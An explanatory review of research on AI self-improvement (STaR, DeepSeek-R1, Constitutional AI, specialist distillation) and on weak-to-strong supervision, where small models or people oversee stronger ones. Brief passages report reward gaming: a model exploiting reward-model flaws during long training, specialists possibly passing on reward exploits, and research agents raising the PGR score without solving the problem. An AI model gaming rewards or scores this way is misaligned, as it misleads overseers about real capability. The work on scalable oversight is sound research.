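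The loop only works if the model sometimes succeeds for the right reasons. GPT-2 was too weak to get started even in arithmetic. Questions with few possible answers cause the opposite problem, because a model can often be right by guessing. If a model reasons soundly in a share s of its attempts and guesses among m options in the rest, the share of kept solutions with sound reasoning is

s / (s + (1 − s)/m)

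If s is 20%, only 33% of the kept solutions to yes-or-no questions would contain reasoning that produced the answer. With the same filter, this share would be 50% for questions with four options and 99.6% for questions with a thousand possible numbers as answers.

STaR also discards every failed attempt that it cannot repair with a hint. The later method V-STaR uses wrong solutions to train a second model that picks out correct ones, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that V-STaR improves test accuracy by 4% to 17%. Yu and colleagues describe newer methods that give wrong attempts a negative weight in fine-tuning. Training only on successes may have another drawback, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that STaR often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

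### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, took this approach much further with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They trained DeepSeek's V3 base model with GRPO and skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human solutions would limit the strategies the model tried. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the required format, but did not evaluate the reasoning itself.

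Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. The model's responses grew longer during training and included more checks and changes of approach, although no fine-tuning example had shown it how. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account of the same project, reports 10,400 training steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

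Like STaR, the method depends on the base model's existing ability. If the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 has only about a 15% chance of containing a correct answer. V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. It also included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose. So although R1-Zero's later training used no demonstrations, its base model had already seen many worked solutions.

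R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek collected several thousand demonstrations, mostly based on R1-Zero's output. Software selected R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions. People rewrote some of them in a more natural style, another model rewrote the rest using these as examples, and people checked the results. The table shows scores at each stage for competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), explicit instructions (IFEval) and general requests (AlpacaEval 2.0).

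| Model | Latest training | AIME | GPQA | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on several thousand demonstrations | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

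The Dev1 row shows how much demonstrations can help once a model has discovered how to solve the problems. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% and made it much better at following instructions. But the final model's science score remained below R1-Zero's, so the readable style may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can become a good teacher without human solutions, and the results of student models later trained on R1's answers confirmed this. It is weaker evidence about tasks that human experts cannot do, because the AIME is a competition for school pupils and every mathematical problem in the training set had a reference answer, so somebody had already solved it.

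### Work that a check cannot score

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. Any line of a written proof may contain a subtle gap. Proofs in formal languages such as Lean avoid this difficulty because software checks each step, but there is no equivalent for a legal brief or a short story.

For such tasks, DeepSeek used human-made training data and a reward model, and kept the reinforcement learning short. It included general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training taught the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning could handle any task with an effective verifier, however hard the task is for people. People would then need to build a reliable verifier instead of writing good answers.

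A check can also accept a correct answer that comes with bad reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a solution that states 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps this solution, and the model then trains on the false multiplication. The paper's method recomputes every arithmetic step, so it rejects the solution. The method cannot catch a false assumption stated in words, because there is no arithmetic to recompute.

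Such errors are common enough to affect training. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identifies six types in the output of a model trained only on final answers. One type is the "miracle step", which reaches a result with no visible connection to the lines before. The problem also occurs in medicine, where exam questions are usually multiple choice. *Gazal-R1* (2025) cites a study in which accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell from 62.3% to 51.9% when answers had to include explanations.

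Repeated sampling makes false successes more likely, because a developer who draws many attempts at a hard problem and keeps any that pass will eventually keep one that passed by luck. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) infers that self-improvement may have a much lower ceiling than automatic scores suggest. Hou and colleagues found that student models could learn from failed attempts, so bad steps need not ruin a dataset. In self-training, though, a model that learns a bad step may repeat it in the solutions it writes for the next round.

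A language model can check reasoning where no fixed rule applies, but it also makes mistakes. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) shows cases in which an untrained verifier correctly marked a solution as wrong and then wrote feedback that called the answer correct. That feedback would give a model no indication that its solution needed changing. The paper's remedy is to train the verifier too, which again requires a reliable source of correct verdicts.

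### Critique and revision under written principles

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the answer key with a list of written principles, called a constitution. As *Institutional AI* (2026) describes it, the supervised stage starts with a model that people have trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The model answers requests designed to draw out harmful replies, criticises each answer under a principle from the list, and rewrites it to address the criticism. Developers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. Reinforcement learning follows, using a model's judgments of harm instead of human ones.

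Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and the model's first answer recommends a spying app. The critique is that this answer helps someone violate another person's privacy. In the revision, the model declines and suggests ways to talk about the lack of trust. The training pair contains only the request and the revision, so the tuned model learns to give the revised answer straight away.

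*Beyond Preferences* (2026) used a small version of this procedure. One prompt asked for a critique under a single principle, with a list of required changes, and a second asked for a revision based only on that critique. The researchers then fine-tuned a Mistral model for one epoch on the original requests and the revised answers.

The method assumes that the model can judge and improve an answer better than it can write one at the first attempt. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses this as a condition:

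R(revised answer) > R(first answer)

where R measures how well an answer follows the principles. This is plausible for privacy or politeness, because the model already knows what a considerate answer looks like and may simply have failed to write one. It is much less plausible for a drug dose the model has never learned. A principle that calls for accurate answers does not supply the correct dose.

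Even a model that has the knowledge may apply the wrong principles. *Reflect* (2026) adapted an older self-criticism method for comparison and found that the model sometimes based its feedback on principles it had probably absorbed in earlier training, such as general harmlessness, instead of the constitution in its prompt. This lowered its score on the given principles. A developer who changes the constitution therefore cannot assume that the model's critiques will change with it.

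A successor, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), tries to train the model to use whichever principles it receives. Each training prompt comes with a constitution drawn at random from a large collection of principles, so memorising one list is no longer enough. The model trains first by supervised fine-tuning on examples of evaluation, critique and revision, and then by reinforcement learning. The training needs no human annotation, but people still have to write the principles.

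How to write the principles is also in dispute. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the reasoning in Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models. Clear rules make behaviour predictable and easier to evaluate, but they can give bad results in situations the rule-writers did not foresee, where judgment adapts better. This creates a trade-off for self-criticism, because a model can check a precise rule more consistently, while a broad principle relies more on the judgment that the training was supposed to improve.

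DeepSeek has extended model-based judging to ordinary tasks that can't be checked automatically. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also grades answers against written rubrics, replacing the separate reward models the company had used to output a single score. Reinforcement learning improves the model's grading along with its answers. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. But a model that grades its own work may overlook the errors it tends to make, so much of the independent evidence has to come from those annotations.

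### Specialists that teach one general model

Several developers in 2026 used reinforcement learning to train a group of specialists and then used them as teachers for a single model. They trained specialists first because, as *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, a verifiable reward applies to one domain, so reinforcement learning can turn one starting model into separate models for mathematics, programming and so on. They then combined the specialists because users want one model that can do everything.

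The alternative is to train on all the domains at once, but developers have found this hard to balance. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, describes attempts that did not produce good results across domains. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons to avoid reinforcement learning on several domains in one model: updates for different skills may conflict if training mixes the domains, and the result may depend on the order if training covers them one at a time.

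DeepSeek-V4's developers gave each specialist some fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its own domain. They also trained separate specialists to reason briefly or at length. More than ten of these then taught one student by on-policy distillation, which entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of the previous model. The loss is a weighted sum over the teachers:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(p ‖ qᵢ)

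where p is the student's distribution, qᵢ that of specialist i, and wᵢ its weight. In practice, the student learns from the specialist relevant to each prompt, such as the mathematics teacher for a geometry problem.

The reports differ on how much of the teacher's output to use. DeepSeek compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary, because estimates based only on the sampled token were noisy and often made training unstable. Storing about 128,000 scores per token for every teacher would have taken too much memory, so DeepSeek stored each teacher's final activations and recomputed the scores when needed. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned from seven specialist teachers, six of them trained with GRPO, using only the sampled token. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) attributes its success with the same method to earlier training, which had given the student basic ability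 in every domain and kept it close to its teachers.

KMed's developers changed the signal used in on-policy distillation. The ordinary signal compares the teacher with the student, while theirs compares the specialist teacher with its base model, the version before specialist training. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, the specialist 0.3 and the base model 0.1. The ordinary signal is log(0.3/0.5), or −0.51, which makes the token less likely. The new signal is log(0.3/0.1), or +1.10, which makes the token more likely because specialist training had raised its probability. The change is meant to pass on what the specialist learned in that training without the rest of its behavior.

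A student trained by several specialist teachers does not necessarily learn the strengths of each. In experiments with Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that such a student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, and gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Feedback on instruction following varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the updates. Rescaling each domain's feedback according to its spread improved the result, mostly by weakening the instruction-following signal.

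Specialist teachers usually start from the same model as the student. Hong and colleagues found that such teachers were easier to learn from than larger ones, but Tang and colleagues found that unintended traits pass most strongly between models with the same origin. A specialist that has learned to exploit its reward could therefore pass on that behavior along with its skill. Motif 3's developers switched off the automatic checks during distillation, so no reward could counteract a teacher's mistake at that stage.

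Distillation combines abilities that specialist models have already learned from answer keys, tests, rubrics and earlier human data. The specialists in mathematics and programming can keep improving as long as developers can find harder problems with reliable checks. In law, writing and research strategy, the best available signal is often a judgment from a person or model that may be less capable than the model being trained.

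## Experiments in which the supervisor is weaker than the model

A model that is more capable than its supervisor will sometimes train on wrong labels, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to repeat the errors. Researchers study this harm by having a small language model supervise a much larger one. In most of these experiments, the larger model becomes more accurate than the labels it trained on, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. The results range from hardly any improvement to almost the accuracy of training on correct labels. It is uncertain how well these results apply to people supervising a model more capable than themselves.

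### A small model in place of the expert

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small base model on true labels to create the weak supervisor, which then labelled new examples, getting some wrong. They fine-tuned a large base model, the student, on those labels, and another copy of the large model on true labels. This copy's accuracy, called the strong ceiling, is an estimate of the best the large model can do.

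The performance gap recovered (PGR) shows how far the student gets from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

With a supervisor that answers 60% of test questions correctly, a student that answers 72% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copied every one of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0. The measure is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a change of one percentage point in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

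The base models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. The researchers tested them on 22 language datasets, converted into questions with two possible answers, and on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move. They also tested how well the models predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred, which is what a reward model does.

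Students did better than their supervisors in almost every pairing. On the language tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even for the widest size gaps, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. In chess, it could exceed 0.4 when the student and supervisor were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. On preference prediction, it was usually about 0.1, which is discouraging because this task is the closest to how developers use human judgments.

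Training through a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next, helped in chess, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all on preferences. For preferences, first continuing next-token training on the conversations and answers, without the human rankings, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

### The confidence loss

The largest improvement on language tasks came from letting the student disagree with its labels. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes the method, called the confidence loss, in this form:

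L = (1 − γ) · CE(student, weak label) + γ · CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is the cross-entropy, the same log loss as in ordinary fine-tuning. The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to one of the two options. The weight γ starts at 0 and grows during training, so the student first learns the task from the weak labels, and its own answers count for more later.

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the weak label is "no". Ordinary fine-tuning pushes that probability towards 0. When γ has reached 0.75, the two terms together pull it towards 0.75, so it hardly changes and the student still answers "yes". If γ were that high from the start, the student would keep nearly all its initial answers, because the second term rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right.

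The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students, and none of the methods Burns and colleagues tried worked consistently on all three tasks. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only slight gains from the confidence loss with a small weight on the student's own answers. Replacing the usual cross-entropy with its reverse, which averages over the student's predictions instead of the labels, helped more consistently.

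### Why a student can do better than its labels

With unlimited data, a student flexible enough to fit every label would become a copy of its supervisor. In practice, training is short and a pretrained student already has relevant knowledge. Suppose a large student is trained on film reviews that a small model has labelled as positive or negative, and the small model often mistakes sarcasm for praise. The student probably already represents the difference between praise and criticism, so it can learn to label reviews that way with a small change to its weights. To reproduce the small model's mistakes, it would also have to learn which kinds of sarcasm that model misses.

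Mistakes that look random to the student partly cancel out, as scattered errors by human demonstrators do, but those that follow a simple rule are easier to learn. If the supervisor labels every review containing the word "great" as positive, the student can pick up that rule from a few hundred examples. In Burns and colleagues' tests with artificial errors, students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate.

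Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit them, but they still copied some. Suppose the supervisor with 60% accuracy and the student with 72% answer 100 questions. If the student keeps 54 of the supervisor's 60 right answers and corrects 18 of its 40 wrong ones, it has copied 22 mistakes and agrees with the supervisor on 76 questions. A student that was always right would agree on only 60. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy, which was common in the experiments, is therefore a sign of imitation.

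When the student was much larger than its supervisor, longer training made it copy the supervisor more. On the preference task, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data. On language tasks with large gaps in size, stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15 with plain fine-tuning and 0.05 with the confidence loss, compared with stopping when the fit to held-out weak labels was best. Finding that peak requires true labels, so these figures show how much performance was lost but not how to avoid the loss in practice.

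Even a student that copies its supervisor's mistakes may represent the task better after training. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations without changing the model. On a group of language tasks, a probe trained on the base model with true labels averaged 72% accuracy, while full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe on true ones raised the probe's accuracy to 78%. The weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the activations, although training the probe still required true labels.

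### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Under certain conditions, the student's improvement is at least as large as its remaining disagreement with its labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves this for numerical predictions with squared error:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 1.

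The result is a form of Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose the supervisor's error has two perpendicular parts, of sizes 1 and 2, so its squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. If the student can represent only the part of size 1, training reproduces that part and leaves out the other. The student then has a squared error of 1 and a misfit of 4.

The proof requires that the student fit the weak labels as closely as it can, so disagreement with the labels caused by failed training brings no gain. It also requires that the student be able to represent the truth and that the set of functions it can learn be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification with cross-entropy. They note that the set of functions a real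 model can learn is usually not convex, and they prove a weaker version for mixtures of several strong models.

The same geometry affects the choice of supervisor. A second supervisor may also have a squared error of 5, but with most of it in the direction the student can represent, so the student inherits a squared error of 4 instead of 1. If the student cannot represent the truth exactly and has a squared error of 2 even with correct labels, its total is 6 with the second supervisor and 3 with the first. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with these figures. The two supervisors are equally accurate on average, but the student ends up worse than its labels only with the second.

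Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data is not always enough to choose between supervisors. They construct two possible truths under which the inputs, the weak labels and the trained students are all identical. Learning from the first supervisor raises the squared error by 1 under one truth and lowers it by 3 under the other. A few correct labels can be enough to choose, and the number needed depends on how the candidate students differ, not on the size of the student's representation. The theory assumes that the student's predictions change in proportion to the labels, which is true of a linear layer trained on fixed activations but not of full fine-tuning.

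### What pretraining has to supply

If the student succeeds because it already represents the task, a student with little pretraining should fail. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on hundreds of pretraining checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models. Only later checkpoints surpassed their supervisors, and the change was abrupt enough for the researchers to call it a phase transition. Students also did better when their activations represented the relevant concepts as linear directions. This is a correlation, and performance and linear representation may both simply improve as a model becomes more competent.

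Their theory describes a simplified student that must find one direction in a high-dimensional space. From a random start, it fails to learn a hard concept in the available training time, even with true labels. If pretraining has brought it close to the right direction, training on weak labels moves it closer until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. The proof guarantees success only when the student starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, depending on the function, but in simulations it succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees.

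The proof applies to functions chosen to be hard to learn from scratch. Other theoretical studies have found weak-to-strong generalization without pretraining under special conditions, such as strong penalties on complicated solutions. For language models, though, the experiment supports the view that weak labels mostly prompt a student to use what it has already learned elsewhere.

### Choosing which weak labels to trust

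Another way to limit the damage from wrong labels is to leave them out. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer is correct. The input is the weak model's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the weak model's answers to new questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

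For multiple-choice questions, the trust function was trained on MMLU and then used to select answers to questions from five other sets. About 98% of the selected answers were right. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The weak supervisor for the OLMo students was a 1-billion-parameter model with an accuracy of 43.1%, and the one for the Qwen students was a 0.6-billion-parameter model with an accuracy of 52.6%.

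| Student | Before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Training on trusted labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels for five of the eight students, better for one and worse for two.

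These results also show that PGR can be high even when training improves the model very little. OLMo2-13B has a PGR of 0.83 after training on random weak labels, but its PGR would have been 0.81 without any training, because it was already far more accurate than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the student's own starting point. By that measure, random weak labels gave 12% of the improvement that true labels gave, and trusted labels gave 96%.

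Filtering had a smaller advantage in mathematics. The trust function was trained on MATH problems and used to select solutions to harder ones, and the students then trained on the selected solutions by reinforcement learning. With filtered solutions from a weak model that solved 4.3% of the test problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 18.9% to 26.6%. It reached 26.0% with unfiltered solutions and 27.4% with true answers, so most of the improvement did not depend on the filter.

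The method needs some correct labels, though not for the target questions. Trust scores carried over between different sets of multiple-choice questions but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. A developer who wants to use them on legal briefs would need other briefs whose quality experts have already established.

Agreement between several supervisors can also indicate which labels to trust. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained a series of weak models on easy questions, with each model concentrating on the tokens that earlier ones had got wrong. It then used the models' weighted vote to label hard questions for the student. This improved students by up to 3.2% on familiar kinds of data and by a little over 2% on harder questions. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to single steps of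 reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. It checked whether several automatic judges agreed on each step and on similar steps. The student did about as well with fewer labelled steps. However, the judges had access to the correct final answer, which would not be available for an unsolved problem.

A different approach is to learn from the weak model's improvement instead of its answers. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that a student trained to match a weak model's token probabilities can at best match that model's performance. The method instead uses how training changed the weak model to adjust the size of the student's own reinforcement learning updates. The student can then move in the same direction without being limited to the weak model's performance.

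### Labels that a model makes consistent by itself

If weak labels mainly bring out knowledge the student already has, a developer might not need a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen and colleagues, describes internal coherence maximization, a method that searches for labels that support one another. In the version for large datasets, a base model first labels every example, and software resolves contradictions, such as two different answers to a sum that are both marked correct. The software then divides the examples into groups, and for each group, a copy of the model trains on all the other groups and relabels the examples in that group. After another check for contradictions, the model trains on the combined labels, and the cycle repeats.

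When a set of labels follows one concept that the model has learned, the model can predict each label from the others. If most true statements are already labelled "true", a copy of the model trained on those labels will tend to correct the exceptions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this and related methods have matched fine-tuning on true labels. The paper's theory predicts success when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generates the right answers. The full procedure therefore still involves supervision, because the model learned what fits together from pretraining on human text.

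Ideas other than truth can also produce a consistent set of labels. If a model has to mark essays as good or bad, labels based on length would be just as predictable as labels based on the quality of the argument. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested related prompting and probing methods on data with such distractions. All of them did worse when another feature was more prominent than truth, and some also did worse when the training set was unbalanced. On questions about values, the methods were often overconfident. Combining several predictors helped with some distractions but did not solve the problem.

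### AI agents that search for better methods

Because PGR is a single number that software can compute, AI agents can try to improve it without a person judging each attempt. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an experiment in which nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do this. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The models' task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Each agent received a vague direction to explore, proposed and ran its own experiments, and shared results with the others.

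Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, which had a PGR of 0.93, looked without using labels for a direction in the student's activations that separated better answers from worse ones. It gave more weight to examples where this direction and the supervisor favored the same answer, and then adjusted the student to prefer the same answer when the order of the two was swapped.

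The figure of 0.97 is probably too high an estimate of how well the method works, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit and so select methods that happened to suit the test set. Some also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries. Results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in checking mathematical answers and 0.47 in checking programs. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in programming.

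The gains did not carry over to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. With Anthropic's own training system, one of the agents' methods improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This method corrects weak labels with the base model's own preferences between answers, and those preferences were too weak in the new data, though the researchers tried only a simple way of measuring them. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues, in their detailed account, identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The test therefore does not show whether the method that reached 0.97 would have worked.

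Transfer was more successful in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark and in models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers already had tests for these faults, so the experiment did not depend on a supervisor that was often wrong.

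### People in place of the small model

The most obvious difference between these experiments and humans supervising a stronger model is that the pretraining text already contains human answers. A base model has read many explanations of school science, so weak labels on science questions only have to bring out what it learned by imitation. An ability beyond any person's might instead come from reinforcement learning and never appear in text. Burns and colleagues partly address this with an image recognition experiment. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a model that had learned from images without category labels, and the student became clearly better than AlexNet. A student can therefore surpass its supervisor without human answers in its pretraining data. However, most people can recognise the objects in such images, so the experiment did not test an ability beyond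 theirs.

Human errors also differ from those of a small model. A small model may miss the point of a long sentence, while people share misconceptions and tend to prefer answers that flatter them. Adding supervisors helps only if their errors differ. If three supervisors each make independent mistakes on 20% of yes-or-no questions, their majority is wrong on 10.4%, but a majority vote doesn't correct a misconception that all three share. In the tests with artificial errors, the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate, which offers some reassurance. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which eight- or nine-year-old children label data for a strong model.

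The student may also learn to predict its supervisor instead of the truth. Pretraining on human writing probably teaches a model what a person would say at least as well as what is true. The OpenAI students had no comparable pretraining on small models' answers, which may be why they were poor at copying them. The confidence loss can reduce imitation. In a few settings, students trained with it agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels they had trained on. But this loss strengthens whatever answer the student currently favours, so if the student already favours the human answer, the loss would make it more confident in that answer. Methods that look for consistent labels have the same weakness, because a widely held set of mistaken beliefs can also be consistent.

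Finally, calculating PGR requires true labels, so all these experiments use questions that somebody can answer, and these may be the easier ones. In response, Agrawal and colleagues trained supervisors on easy questions and had them label hard ones, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues transferred their trust function from standard mathematics problems to harder ones. This is closer to the real situation, in which people can check simple work and need help with the rest, but the hard questions still had known answers.

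Burns and colleagues mention a proposal called "sandwiching", in which human non-experts supervise a model on work they cannot judge well, such as medical advice, and experts then measure how good the result is. This would include real human errors and still give a reliable score, as long as the experts can judge the work. On tasks the experts cannot judge either, a method could fail without anyone noticing.
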